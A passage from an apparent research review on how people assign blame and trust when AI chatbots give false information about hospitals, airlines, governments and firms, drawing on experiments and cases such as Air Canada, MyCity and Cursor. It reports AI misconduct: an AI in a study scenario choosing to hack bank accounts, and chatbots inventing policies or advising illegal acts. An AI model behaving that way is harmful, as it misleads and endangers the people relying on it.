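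Adding another party to a story can also reduce someone's blame. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, gave people in the UK and US a story in which a user asked an AI to make money and the AI chose to hack bank accounts. In the first study, 50 participants rated the AI's blame at 78 out of 100 and the user's at 45. In another version, where the user ordered the hacking, the AI's blame was rated at 47 and the user's at 87. In a further experiment, participants judged the AI's developer to be a strong cause of the harm, although the developer came early in the chain of events. Adding the developer reduced the causal role they assigned to the user but not to the AI.

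The same might happen if somebody reminded a disappointed patient that a company built the chatbot. But the hospital, unlike the user, didn't order the AI to do anything, and hacking a bank is a far more vivid offence than getting a clinic's hours wrong. A more useful finding is that people blamed the AI heavily when it seemed to have made its own choice. A patient may blame a chatbot if she pictures it composing an answer, but she has less reason to if she pictures it passing on the hospital's information, as citations and phrases such as "the hospital advises" encourage her to do.

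Studies that let people explain their judgments in their own words also find that they blame several parties. In *Perceptions of AI Bad Behavior* (2025), some participants blamed the programmer, but in every scenario some blamed the person talking to the AI for not understanding its limits or not walking away. *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025) examined manipulative chatbot behaviour. In a case of opaque reasoning, 13 participants blamed the model, 11 the company and 2 the user. Some saw disclaimers about possible errors as the company's attempt to deflect blame. Participants in *Who's Sorry Now* (2025) distinguished between the code, the programmer and the company, and cited hallucination as the error most likely to make them stop using a chatbot.

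That last result is encouraging for institutions because it implies that people who recognise a hallucination will blame the assistant for it. But participants in these three studies judged only the chatbot, its makers and its user, so the results can't show how much people would blame an institution such as a hospital or an agency.

### The people standing next to the machine

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term *moral crumple zone* for cases where people blame an automated system's failure on the nearest human operator, who had only limited control over the system. The front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, the operator takes the blame, which protects the technology and the company that made it. Nguyen and colleagues see the leaking of blame in their experiment as a related phenomenon.

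The term describes an operator inside the system, such as a pilot with an autopilot. Applying it to an institution that an outside assistant has misdescribed is a stretch, because a hospital, for example, does not operate ChatGPT. The term better fits the institution's front-line staff. When Google's summary invented a pizza deal, diners yelled at the restaurant's employees instead of complaining to Google, at least at first. The employees had no control over the summary, but they were the only people within reach.

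A series of experiments supports the idea that people shift responsibility from an AI to the human working with it. In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) had participants read about a two-member team at a bank that had mishandled loan applications, for example by discriminating against applicants. One member was a human employee, and some participants imagined being that employee. The other was either a human colleague or an AI. Participants were not told which member had made the mistake. The table shows the average responsibility they assigned to the employee, on a scale from 0 to 100.

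| Study | Participants | Whom they judged | Beside an AI | Beside a colleague |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 302 | Themselves | 48 | 41 |
| 2, serious harm | 602 in both versions | Someone else | about 65 | 51 |
| 2, minor harm | | Someone else | 65 | 54 |
| 3 | 296 | Themselves | 59 | 48 |
| 4 | 601 in both versions | Someone else | 64 | 55 |
| 4 | | Themselves | 56 | 45 |

The shift of 7 to 14 points appeared in all four studies, even when participants had to take the extra responsibility themselves. Nyilasy and colleagues attribute it to autonomy, arguing that people see an AI as carrying out instructions within fixed limits and so assume that the human had the real choice. In the second study, perceived autonomy statistically accounted for a little under half of the effect. The researchers did not preregister the studies, and the first result was only just significant (*p* = .036), but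 the later effects were larger and consistent.

This result may differ from Carro and Lagnado's, whose participants blamed the AI more than the user, because of how the studies described the AI's role. Carro and Lagnado's story made it explicit that the AI had chosen to hack the banks, while Nyilasy and colleagues left it open who had done what. People may blame an AI when they can see that it made the decision, and blame the human when they can't. A patient given a wrong answer usually can't tell, since she doesn't know whether the chatbot invented the clinic or copied it from somewhere.

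Even so, the experiment is only an analogy. The bank employee worked with the AI on a shared task, but when someone consults an outside assistant, the human working with the AI is the user, not the hospital. Taken literally, the finding implies that the woman at the eye clinic will blame herself for not ringing first. It would imply that she blames the hospital only if she sees the hospital and the chatbot as partners of some kind, for instance because the chatbot cited the hospital's website.

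Two experiments on experts who use AI are less directly relevant to misplaced blame, because the experts really did make mistakes. In the first, *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (Kim, Daneshi and colleagues, 2026), 157 participants planned a semester's courses with a human adviser. The adviser worked alone, asked an AI to check the plan, or had an AI that monitored the session and flagged problems. In some versions the adviser overlooked an invalid course. Every participant still ended up with a valid schedule. Those who had seen a mistake trusted the adviser less and were less willing to use the adviser again, but the AI gained no trust for helping to correct it.

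The second study, by Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026), used the same design in a medical setting. The 166 participants imagined being patients and watched a simulated ultrasound scan for a blood clot in a deep vein. A technician's mistake again lowered people's opinion of the technician, even though the scan eventually succeeded. When the researchers combined these results with those from academic advising, mistakes lowered all eight shared ratings of the human expert, but the expert's performance had little effect on trust in the AI. In the medical study, participants also saw technicians as more expert when the AI monitored them automatically than when they worked alone or asked it for help.

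These studies show that people judge the human and the AI separately, and that evidence about one does not automatically change the rating of the other. They do not show misplaced blame, because it was reasonable for participants to think less of an adviser who had missed a problem. They also measured trust rather than blame, and people can lose trust in an adviser without blaming anyone. A closer test for hospitals would reverse the roles, with an AI that makes the mistake and a receptionist who corrects it. If the same pattern held, participants would not rate the receptionist more highly for being right.

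A patient who blames the receptionist also has what looks like evidence, a screenshot of the AI's confident answer, perhaps with a link to the hospital's own site. *Cognitive Blame Is Socially Shaped* argues that communities expect people to back up their blame with evidence, partly because unfounded accusations are harmful.

### Whether some of the blame is fair

Institutions arguably deserve part of this blame. A hospital benefits from its good name and already has reason to monitor newspapers and review sites. Asking the main chatbots a few questions about its services takes little effort. Adrian Holovaty tried ChatGPT himself and found out why Soundslice was receiving pictures of guitar tablature. On this view, a hospital that never checks is negligent, much like one that ignores a wrong phone number in the local directory.

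A hospital can check its entry in a directory, but it can't see the answers AI assistants give about it in private conversations. Those answers also vary with the wording of the question, the version of the model and chance. Suppose a chatbot invents an eye clinic at the hospital in one answer out of 50. An employee who asked about the clinic 20 times would still have about a two in three chance of never seeing the error (0.98 to the power of 20 is 0.67), and would first have to think of asking about a clinic that doesn't exist. If the error does turn up, the hospital can't edit the answer as it could edit its own page, or find the patients who have already read it.

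Both Malle's path model and the definition of responsibility used here require an ability to prevent the harm as well as a duty to do so, so an institution's duty should extend only as far as it can act. It can keep its own pages current and clear, check the questions that patients ask most often, and respond when someone reports an error. A hospital deserves some of a patient's anger if it has already heard about the same false claim from five others and done nothing, but not if it has never heard of the claim. It is also fair to expect more of a large hospital group with a communications department than of a two-doctor practice, because the group can do more.

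Even an article that was accurate when published can contribute to an error. EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025) describes Copilot stating that Sweden had not yet joined NATO, citing an outdated CBC story from 2023. CBC could in theory add a warning to every old article, but Copilot's failure to consider the story's date did far more to cause the error.

Institutions are gaining some control over AI summaries. Reeves notes that in June 2026 the CMA, Britain's competition regulator, ruled that Google must let publishers opt out of its AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results. This gives publishers more power, and perhaps people may fairly expect more of them as a result. But opting out only withholds a publisher's own pages. If a hospital had the same right and used it, a summary could still describe the hospital from directories and forums, and might well be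 less accurate without the official page. An institution that runs its own assistant has far more control, and so less excuse for the assistant's errors. Mercieca and Castillo (2026), in *Who is to blame when AI fails?*, find that researchers have paid limited attention to how customers judge these errors.

Misplaced blame can also leave the error uncorrected. *Cognitive Blame Is Socially Shaped* points out that criticism often serves to correct the behaviour of the person at fault. When a patient complains to a hospital about an AI answer that the hospital neither wrote nor saw, the complaint reaches people who can't fix the model. Unless somebody passes it on, the developer has no reason to change anything, and the next patient may get the same answer.

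## Blame when the institution runs the chatbot or uses AI as an excuse

A hospital is more responsible for what a chatbot on its own website says than for what ChatGPT says about it. It chose to use the chatbot, gave it the hospital's name and could have tested it before any patient saw it. It can usually read the conversations too. If the chatbot invents a Saturday eye clinic in one out of 50 answers about eye care, and gives 1,000 such answers in a month, the logs should contain about 20 with the error, and an employee can search for them. Blaming the hospital is fair because it has both a duty to prevent the error and the means to do so.

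The hospital's name on the chatbot also encourages people to rely on it. A patient has little reason to call the hospital to check what she read on its own site. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) points out that an invented policy in a company's support channel has the same authority for the customer as a real one.

The developer can still deserve part of the blame. Most hospitals can't build a language model, and a developer that exaggerated its product's accuracy has misled the hospital as well as the patients. But the hospital could have chosen a narrower tool, such as one that only displays passages from official pages, or gone without a chatbot.

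### Telling the two kinds of assistant apart

Users can easily miss the difference between an institution's own assistant and an outside one, because the two can look alike and run on the same models. America.gov, the US government's new chatbot, uses Google's Gemini and Elon Musk's Grok (Lotz, 2026, *Ask Trump's AI chatbot who won in 2020*). At the launch, President Trump said that anyone who had used Grok, Gemini or ChatGPT would "understand instantly" how to use it (Legum, 2026, *Watch Trump's new chatbot debunk his lies*). That familiarity makes the site easy to use, but citizens who ask America.gov and an outside chatbot the same question may not notice that only America.gov's answer is official.

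Someone who mistakes a Google summary for a hospital's own answer will blame the hospital for Google's error. People may also excuse the hospital for an error it should have caught if they think of its assistant as "just ChatGPT". Nobody seems to have measured how common either mistake is.

### Air Canada

On 11 November 2022, the day their grandmother died, Jake Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked the site's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. According to its answer, a customer who had already travelled could still claim the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The answer linked to an Air Canada page with the opposite rule, that the airline did not accept claims after travel.

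Moffatt bought two one-way tickets, applied for the reduction six days later and then exchanged emails with the airline for months. In February 2023 an Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot, but the airline still refused the refund.

The dispute went to a small claims body in British Columbia. In the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), tribunal member Christopher Rivers found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on it. He ordered Air Canada to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, of which 650.88 were damages and the rest interest and fees. (Two of the sums in the ruling are off by ten dollars each. With correct addition, the damages come to 670.88.)

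Air Canada argued that it could not be held liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot, and gave no reason. Rivers took this to imply that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, called that "a remarkable submission", and held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website. The case is famous for this implied claim, which PYMNTS, citing the American Bar Association, describes as the airline's own argument. Air Canada's actual argument is arguably even stranger, since it would also excuse the airline when a human employee gives a customer the wrong rule.

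Air Canada also argued that the correct rule was available on another page of its website. Rivers saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of the site against another, or know which part to believe. An institution could fairly make Air Canada's argument if it had published the right information and an outside assistant had garbled it, but here both versions came from the airline.

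Lawyers mostly agree on the outcome, but some doubt that the ruling carries much weight. In a message to a legal discussion list titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, Hedley (2024) called the ruling a low-level decision that analysed the problem "rather superficially". Barry Sookman (2024) saw it as an incremental development of existing law on pre-programmed tools. Air Canada also weakened its own defence by citing its tariff terms without supplying the relevant text.

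The Air Canada case may not involve a hallucination. The airline gave the tribunal no information about what kind of chatbot it used, and Moffatt consulted it about three weeks before the release of ChatGPT. It may have been a simple program that displayed a sentence an employee had written. This hardly affects who is to blame, because the airline gave customers the answer either way.

### MyCity and Cursor

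New York City launched its MyCity chatbot in October 2023 to help business owners understand the city's rules. In March 2024 the news site The Markup found that its answers encouraged them to break those rules. The chatbot said, for example, that employers could take a cut of their workers' tips and that landlords could turn away tenants who paid with housing vouchers, both of which are illegal in New York. The mayor at the time, Eric Adams, kept the chatbot online, and the city strengthened a disclaimer that its answers were not legal advice. His successor, Zohran Mamdani, said in January 2026 that he planned to shut it down as he looked for budget savings.

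A restaurant owner who kept the tips because of such an answer could have faced a penalty from the city that supplied it. The disclaimer was a weak defence, since the chatbot existed to explain rules to people who didn't know them. Critics could already fault the city for poor testing, but its responsibility grew after The Markup's report because it was then offering the public a tool it knew was unreliable.

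In April 2025, some customers of Cursor, a tool for writing software with AI, found that logging in on one computer logged them out on another. When one of them emailed the company, "Sam" from customer support replied that this was intended, because a new policy limited each subscription to one device. Sam was an AI, and the policy did not exist. Customers complained on Reddit, and some said they were cancelling. Michael Truell, one of the company's founders, apologised, explained that the bot had made up the policy and promised that the company would label its AI replies.

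The customers believed a false policy, but they were right to blame Cursor because the reply had come from its own support address. A technical fault was logging them out, which people may forgive, but Sam's reply made it look like a deliberate restriction on something they had paid for. Malle's path model predicts that people consider motives when an act seems intentional, so customers who read Sam's message would have been judging Cursor's motives when the real issue was a bug. Because Sam had a human name and no AI label, they had no particular reason to suspect a hallucination.

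### America.gov

America.gov, which Trump launched on 29 September 2026, drew attention partly for correct answers. The site collects information from more than 29,000 official sources, according to The News International's *US launches America.gov, an AI chatbot for navigating federal services* (2026). On the first day, its answers contradicted the president on the 2020 election, which he falsely claims to have won, and on the attack on the US Capitol. Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat, posted one of them with the comment "Finally, a straight answer from someone in the Trump administration." The joke depended on treating the chatbot as part of the government.

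The next day the chatbot refused to answer some of the same questions. The Straits Times' *US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026) reports that it declined to provide "political commentary or analysis of past elections", though it still contradicted Trump's claim that inflation under Joe Biden had been the worst ever. Lotz received refusals at about 9:15 that morning, while a colleague in Arkansas was told plainly that Biden had won. By the time her article appeared that afternoon, Lotz was getting plain answers again.

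Legum's subtitle stated that the chatbot "was censored". That is possible, but the other reports don't establish it. David Nesting, a former federal technology official, told Lotz that the model may treat such questions as borderline between factual and too political, so its response could vary by chance. Gemini and Grok may also handle them differently, and the site stores some answers for up to two hours. Rumman Chowdhury of the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation agreed that it could be chance, but said the chatbot's restrictions might also be shaping its answers to suit the president or his party. The White House said only that the site would continue to be updated.

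If ChatGPT gave two people different answers about the election, most would probably blame the software. When a government's chatbot does the same, people have good reason to suspect that someone ordered it, because the government controls the chatbot's instructions and has an interest in the answer. The public can't see those instructions, and the chatbot refused to disclose them when Lotz asked. Even if the refusals were due to chance, people could fairly criticise the government for leaving citizens unable to find that out.

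In *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions*, Gounder (2026) asked the chatbot 37 questions about autism, vaccines and other subjects for CBS News and got both right and wrong answers. The White House promises "simple answers only from official government sources", and the health answers cite agencies run by Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary. Restricting a chatbot to official sources makes it less likely to invent answers, but does not help if an official page is wrong. A false answer about vaccines could come from the chatbot misreporting a page or from an agency publishing bad advice. The government is responsible in both cases, but it would have to fix the software in the first case and the advice in the second.

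An institution's health expertise doesn't guarantee that its chatbot is reliable. Fortune (2024) reported that SARAH, the World Health Organization's own assistant, gave wrong medical answers. When a user asked where to get a mammogram in Washington, DC, SARAH gave no answer, which is unhelpful but safer than an invented address. Such errors could soon have more serious consequences at America.gov. Lotz reports that its next version, due in early 2027, will let people complete forms and applications, so a wrong answer about eligibility could end up in somebody's claim.

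### What the public thinks of companies' own chatbots

Most people say that a company should answer for its own chatbot. Research Live's *Brands deemed ‘most to blame’ for chatbot errors, study suggests* describes a YouGov survey of 18,000 consumers in 17 markets. Asked who is responsible for making sure that a chatbot gives accurate information, 54% chose the company using it and 26% chose the developer. Only 3% chose the customer, and 3% said nobody. The survey's date is uncertain, and opinions may have changed as people have become more used to chatbots.

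In a broader question, 71% said companies should generally be held responsible for wrong information that a chatbot gives on their behalf. Slightly more said the same about errors by customer service staff (76%) and on companies' websites (79%). So people seem to make a small allowance for chatbots, but a much smaller one than Air Canada wanted. The allowance was about the same size in countries with very different attitudes to company responsibility. In the UK, 81% would hold the company responsible for its chatbot and 88% for its website, compared with 57% and 67% in France.

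The British figure is 46 points above the 35% of UK adults who told Ipsos that a news source should be held responsible for an error in an AI summary. The comparison is rough because the surveys covered different industries and used different questions. But the gap is so large that people probably do distinguish between a company's own chatbot and an outside assistant when a question makes clear which one it means. The difference is often less clear when people use a real chatbot than when they answer a survey.

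The headline on Research Live's article overstates the data. The 54% were saying who has a duty to ensure accuracy, not whom they had blamed for a particular error. People can hold a company to a strict standard in principle and still forgive it when its chatbot misleads them.

### Whether using an algorithm softens the blame

Experiments that describe a specific failure give mixed results. The most encouraging for companies are the eight in *When Algorithms Fail* (Srinivasan and Sarial-Abi, 2021). Participants reacted less negatively to a brand when an algorithm had caused the harm than when a person had. Srinivasan and Sarial-Abi's explanation is that people tend to see less of a mind in an algorithm and so hold it less responsible for the harm.

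This leniency weakened when the algorithm seemed more human, used machine learning, did a subjective task or interacted with customers. A support chatbot with a name and a friendly manner has at least three of these features, so companies should not count on the same leniency for an assistant such as Cursor's Sam.

*Algorithmic discrimination in public service provision* (Alon-Barkat, Busuioc and colleagues, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment with 2,483 people in the Netherlands. Participants held a public organisation no less responsible for discrimination by an algorithm than for discrimination by a human official. They held it more responsible if it had developed the algorithm itself than if an outside company had. A public body could therefore escape some blame by buying its software, although it would still have chosen the supplier and used the results. New York City's MyCity chatbot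 ran on Microsoft's technology, but that would be a poor reason to excuse the city.

Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy, in *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers*, tested whether officials can avoid blame by citing an algorithm's advice. Legal scholars had worried that a judge who followed a computer's risk score could point to the score if things went wrong, while one who overrode it would have no excuse. In the experiment's scenario, a judge gives probation to a repeat drunk driver, who then causes another crash and kills a pedestrian. In some versions, the judge decides alone. In others, the judge follows or rejects advice from an algorithm, a probation officer or both.

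Following the algorithm did not protect the judge from blame. In the first study, which pooled two samples totaling 2,765 Americans, people rated blame on a 100-point scale. Compared with a judge who decided alone, they blamed the judge 9 points more for following the algorithm's advice and 6 points more for rejecting it. Advice from the probation officer had similar effects, so people did not seem to treat the algorithm as special. These differences are small, and they were not statistically significant in a second study of 1,423 people. The safest conclusion is that the algorithm made little difference to how much people blamed the judge.

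Respondents in the first study also blamed the algorithm, but they did not blame the judge any less for it. The second study may explain why, since people who thought the judge had relied too much on the algorithm blamed the judge more. Respondents often stressed the judge's duty to decide, with comments such as "they hold the office". Ozer and colleagues warn that this part of the analysis is not very robust. They also found that people with the most trust in experts blamed a judge who had overridden the algorithm about 33% more than people with the least trust did.

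The studies disagree partly because they measure different things. Srinivasan and Sarial-Abi measured reactions to a brand, while the Dutch researchers asked who was responsible. A customer can be less angry with an airline because a computer made the mistake and still think the airline owes her a refund. YouGov's figures fit both findings, since people were only slightly less likely to hold companies responsible for chatbots than for staff.

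The comparisons also differ, because an algorithm replaced a person in the brand experiments and the Dutch study, whereas Ozer and colleagues added an algorithm to a judge who still made the final decision. People may see less need to blame a human when none was directly involved than when an official signed the order. A public office probably also has a stricter duty than a commercial service, and discrimination or a death is harder to excuse than a faulty product. None of these studies varied all these factors together, so it is unclear which matters most.

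None of these studies tested a case in which a public body's chatbot gives a citizen a wrong answer. Such a chatbot acts without an official's approval, as in the brand experiments, but it has the authority of a public office. The Dutch result is probably the better guide, because it concerns what citizens expect of a public body when software has failed them.

### When AI takes blame that belongs to an institution

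Misplaced blame can also fall on the AI and spare an institution that is at fault. In 2020 Stanford Medical Center's list for its first Covid-19 vaccines included only 7 of its more than 1,300 resident physicians, although many residents worked with infected patients. The list also included some administrators and people working from home. Joo recounts in *It's the AI's fault, not mine* that the leadership apologised and blamed "very complex algorithms" for the oversight. At least 100 residents protested, some chanting "Algorithm sucks". But somebody set the priorities that the algorithm followed, and somebody at the hospital could have read the list before using it.

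*Hiding Behind Machines* (Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, 2022) reports a laboratory experiment in Germany that tested whether this kind of excuse works. Each of the 149 participants solved logic puzzles and then chose whether their own answers or an agent's would determine another participant's pay. The agent was another person for about half of them and an algorithm for the rest. The researchers programmed the algorithm to make as many errors as the people in the room, so neither agent was a better choice. The affected participants could then add up to €4 to the decision-maker's pay or take up to €4 away. The table shows the average adjustment in cents.

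| Agent available | Outcome | Decision-maker used own answers | Decision-maker delegated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another person | Good | +203 | +209 |
| Another person | Bad | +73 | +83 |
| Algorithm | Good | +238 | +270 |
| Algorithm | Bad | +85 | +130 |

After a failure, people were more generous to decision-makers who had delegated to the algorithm than to those who had failed personally (*p* = 0.041). Delegating to another person brought no significant benefit. Feier and colleagues conclude that machines can help people avoid punishment.

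The evidence for this is weaker than it sounds. It rests on a difference of 44 cents in one of four comparisons, and the experiment did not directly test whether the algorithm gave more protection than the human agent. A rough version of that test, based on the published figures, gives a *p*-value of about 0.2, so the algorithm's apparent advantage could easily be chance. Participants were also not significantly more likely to delegate to the algorithm (about 56%) than to the other person (about 46%).

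Making an AI seem human might make it a better scapegoat. Joo tested this in three studies with scenarios based on real incidents, such as the vaccine list. In the first, 180 people divided 100% of the responsibility among the AI, its programmer, the company and the government. People who rated the AI one point higher on a 7-point scale of how much of a mind it seemed to have gave it about 4 percentage points more of the responsibility, on average, and the company about 3 fewer.

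The 163 participants in the second study blamed an AI more if they read that it had a name, a dog and a favourite film. This time they rated each party separately, and these details did not reduce the blame they gave the company. In the third study, participants again divided 100% of the blame among the parties, and the company's share fell again when the AI was named Tony and liked playing the guitar. This result is fragile because Joo used one-sided tests. Neither the rise in blame for Tony nor the fall for the company would be significant with the usual two-sided test.

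How blame is measured explains much of this. If the shares must add up to 100%, more blame for the AI means less for someone else. With separate ratings, a person can blame both the AI and the company fully, as Ozer and colleagues' respondents did with the algorithm and the judge. An angry patient can also blame both fully, while a jury dividing damages has to make trade-offs. In all of Joo's studies, the AI also got a smaller share of the blame than the company, even when it had a name and hobbies.

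Earlier research is also inconsistent. Feier and colleagues cite studies in which people put less blame on humans who monitored an AI than on humans who worked without one. Nyilasy and colleagues' bank experiments found the opposite. People also tend to feel less outrage when an algorithm discriminates than when a person does. This could help an institution even if people still hold it responsible, because outrage leads them to protest or complain.

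People can also suspect AI when nobody has offered it as an excuse. The Associated Press (2026) reported in *Tech outages are piling up* that technology outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the National Security Agency (NSA), a US intelligence agency, between 11 and 17 November 2026. A network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration caused the longest nationwide grounding of flights in 25 years. The outages drew attention to AI, but the government and the companies said there was no evidence of a link between the outages or of a cyberattack. Microsoft said AI had not caused its outage.

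A stranded passenger who blamed AI for the grounding would have had no evidence and would have overlooked the agency whose network failed. But statements from the organisations involved aren't conclusive, because a company that sells AI, such as Microsoft, has a reason to deny that AI was at fault, and a hospital that uses an algorithm may find it convenient to blame the algorithm.

AI may have played an indirect part in at least one of the outages. Organisations have been rushing to repair security flaws that AI systems found in their software, and hurried repairs can cause failures. The US director of national intelligence attributed the NSA's outage to this kind of work. If that is right, AI was part of the cause, but people at the agency still decided how quickly to install the repairs and how much to test them first. They may have been right to hurry if attackers could find the same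 flaws.

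## Whether AI errors lower trust in institutions

No published experiment seems to have measured people's trust in an institution before and after showing them an outside assistant's false claim about it. The 42% who told Ipsos they would trust a news source less were predicting their own reaction. Most related experiments concern AI that an institution runs itself, and their results are mixed. A small calculation helps explain why the same kind of error might greatly reduce trust in one case and barely affect it in another.

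### How one error could change trust

Suppose a patient reads in a chatbot's answer that her hospital's blood-test clinic is open until eight, but she arrives at six and finds the door locked. Before this, she thought there was an 80% chance that the hospital was reliable (odds of 4 to 1). She also assumes that a reliable hospital causes a third as many errors of this kind as an unreliable one. These numbers are invented for illustration.

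Let *q* be the share of such errors that she would expect to come from the hospital if it were unreliable. The rest come from elsewhere, such as the chatbot, and are equally common whether or not the hospital is reliable. For every 100 errors she would meet if the hospital were unreliable, she would meet 100 × [(1 − *q*) + *q*/3] if it were reliable. By Bayes' rule, each error therefore multiplies her odds that the hospital is reliable by (1 − *q*) + *q*/3. The table shows her belief that the hospital is reliable after one, three and five errors with separate causes.

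| Share *q* | Odds multiplied by | After one error | After three errors | After five errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13 | 0.91 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.54 | 0.35 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.57 | 0.13 | 0.02 |

If she mostly suspects the chatbot, one error barely lowers her confidence in the hospital. If she never considers the chatbot, perhaps because she has forgotten where she read the hours, she loses much of that confidence. If she learns for certain that the chatbot made the hours up, the error is not evidence about the hospital, and her belief should stay at 0.80.

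Small losses add up only if the errors are separate. A chatbot that gives the wrong closing time today may well give it again tomorrow, both to her and to her neighbour. She is about as likely to meet the same error again whether or not the hospital is reliable, so each repeat should leave her odds roughly unchanged. With *q* at 0.5, meeting the same error three times should leave her at 0.73, while three separate errors would leave her at 0.54. People may not allow for this, especially when the claim reaches them through a chatbot, a search summary and a friend who all relied on the same source. A repeat does carry new information if the hospital's own page was wrong, somebody reported it, and it is still wrong a month later.

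Visits without errors restore trust, but slowly. Suppose the hospital is the only possible source of errors, and that errors occur in 6 of every 100 visits to an unreliable hospital and 2 of every 100 visits to a reliable one. Each visit without an error then multiplies the odds that the hospital is reliable by 98/94, or about 1.04. At that rate, it takes about 26 such visits to make up for one error, or 13 years for someone who visits twice a year.

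### When a government's own algorithm fails

*Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) reports the most detailed experiments on AI errors and public institutions, with 13 preregistered studies and 3,724 participants in total. In most of the studies, participants read that either an algorithm or a person working for a public agency had made serious mistakes, then judged how likely another algorithm or person was to fail at a different agency.

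One article was based on the case of Tammy Dobbs, an Arkansas woman with cerebral palsy. The state had given her 56 hours of home care a week, but in 2016 its algorithm cut this to 32 without explanation. Half the participants instead read that a person had made the cut. Participants then rated how likely an algorithm, or a person, was to get disability benefits wrong in Kentucky. The table shows the average ratings from five of the studies, on a scale from 1 (unlikely to fail) to 7 (likely to fail).

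| Failure described | Participants | Another algorithm | Another person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disability benefits | 205 | 5.32 | 4.84 |
| Welfare payments in the UK | 300, representative of the US | 4.81 | 4.30 |
| Accusations of benefit fraud | 202 technology workers | 5.30 | 4.78 |
| Unemployment benefits | 502 | 5.44 | 4.77 |
| Police monitoring of child abuse | 200 | 5.42 | 4.45 |

Longoni and colleagues call this greater tendency to generalize from one algorithm's failure to another *algorithmic transference*. They argue that people see algorithms as an outside group whose members are much alike, while they know that people differ. In the study of unemployment benefits, participants rated the algorithms that do such work as more similar to one another (5.60) than the people who do it (4.46), and this difference statistically accounted for most of the effect. Scores on a 16-question test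 of knowledge about AI made no difference, and the technology workers showed the effect as well.

A further study tested the explanation by telling some participants that states use different contractors, so their algorithms have little in common. With this information, participants' expectation that a second algorithm would fail dropped from 5.28 to 4.64, close to the 4.45 for a second person. If participants had simply disliked algorithms, the information should have made little difference.

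Human oversight also removed the transfer. After reading that an algorithm had failed in Michigan, participants rated the likelihood that an algorithm in Ohio would fail at 5.39 if it made the final decision, but at 4.30 if it only assisted a person who did. They rated a person working alone at 4.60. The wording may have contributed to this difference, since participants read that the assisted method uses algorithms "to enhance and augment" human intelligence, while the other method replaces it. The study measured expected mistakes, so it does not show that oversight protects trust in the agency.

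Only the police study measured trust directly. Participants read that either an algorithm or a person had failed in monitoring child abuse for the Allegheny County police. They then rated how much they would trust the Rhode Island police if that department gave the same work to an algorithm or a person. Trust averaged 2.52 out of 7 after the algorithm's failure and 4.02 after the person's.

People trusted a department with an algorithm 1.5 points less than one with a person. That gap is very large, but the failure probably did not cause all of it. Many people would trust a police force less just for leaving child protection to an algorithm. The study's own analysis fits this, since the greater expectation of further mistakes accounted for 0.36 points of the gap, or about a quarter. The study had no group that read about no failure, so it does not show how much people would have trusted either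 department if nothing had gone wrong elsewhere.

Three other studies tested whether people would still use a public service. In one, parents of young children rated how unlikely they were to apply for family benefits if they needed them. The average was 3.97 out of 7 when an algorithm had failed in another state and their own state also used one, compared with 2.93 when a person had failed and their own state used people. This reluctance could cost families money, because those who don't apply don't receive the benefits. These studies also lacked a group that read about no failure, and they measured intentions rather than behavior.

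In all of these studies, the agencies themselves used the algorithms. A citizen who trusts a police force less because it uses an algorithm is reacting to the force's own decision. A hospital doesn't decide what ChatGPT says about it, so the results can't be applied directly to outside assistants.

These findings suggest that failures spread between things that people see as alike. If so, an error by ChatGPT should lower confidence in other AI systems before it lowers confidence in a hospital. *The AI Double Standard* (2024) reports that people judge all AIs for the wrongdoing of one. De Freitas (2025) writes in *Don't Let an AI Failure Harm Your Brand* that consumers typically lose trust in other AI systems when one fails. A hospital that launches its own assistant could therefore face distrust caused by another organization's chatbot. Longoni and colleagues' remedy might help if the hospital's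 assistant really does differ from ChatGPT, because the hospital could then explain how.

A government's use of AI can also change trust when no error has occurred. In *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025) had 1,198 people in the UK read descriptions of officials or AI systems handling taxes, welfare claims and bail. Average trust in government was 3.71 when the description stressed the benefits of AI, compared with 3.21 when officials did the work, but people also felt they had less control. Other descriptions listed the benefits but added that the government could become dependent on AI, that nobody could see how the AI reached decisions, or that citizens could not effectively challenge those decisions. Each addition lowered trust below the level for officials.

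Wuttke and colleagues found that a one-paragraph description was enough to change people's answers about whether "the government" acts in citizens' best interests and makes good decisions. Changes produced this easily may also fade quickly, and the researchers asked their questions straight after each description. Showing a lasting loss of trust would require a second measurement weeks later.

### Less trust and more use

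Trust in an institution and use of it can move in opposite directions. The best evidence comes from a field experiment at the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* (SZ), a respected Munich daily, reported in *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption* (Campante, Durante and colleagues, 2026). In February and March 2025, 17,199 of the newspaper's readers took a quiz. About half of them saw three pairs of pictures and had to say which ones AI had generated. The others had to say in which countries real news photographs had been taken.

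The AI quiz was very hard, and participants got only 28% of the answers right, compared with 88% in the other quiz. Among those who took the AI quiz, concern about misinformation rose by 0.31 standard deviations, and trust fell slightly in every outlet they rated, including SZ. On a scale from 0 to 3, trust in SZ fell by only about 0.02 points from an average of around 2.9. The general fall in trust in news was also small, at 0.1 standard deviations in the working paper by Campante and colleagues and 0.05 in the slides they presented in July 2026.

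Yet the same people used SZ more. Their visits to its pages rose by 2.5% relative to the other group in the three days after the quiz, though the increase averaged about 1.5% over two weeks. Five months later, about 3% of subscribers who had taken the AI quiz had cancelled, compared with about 4% of the others.

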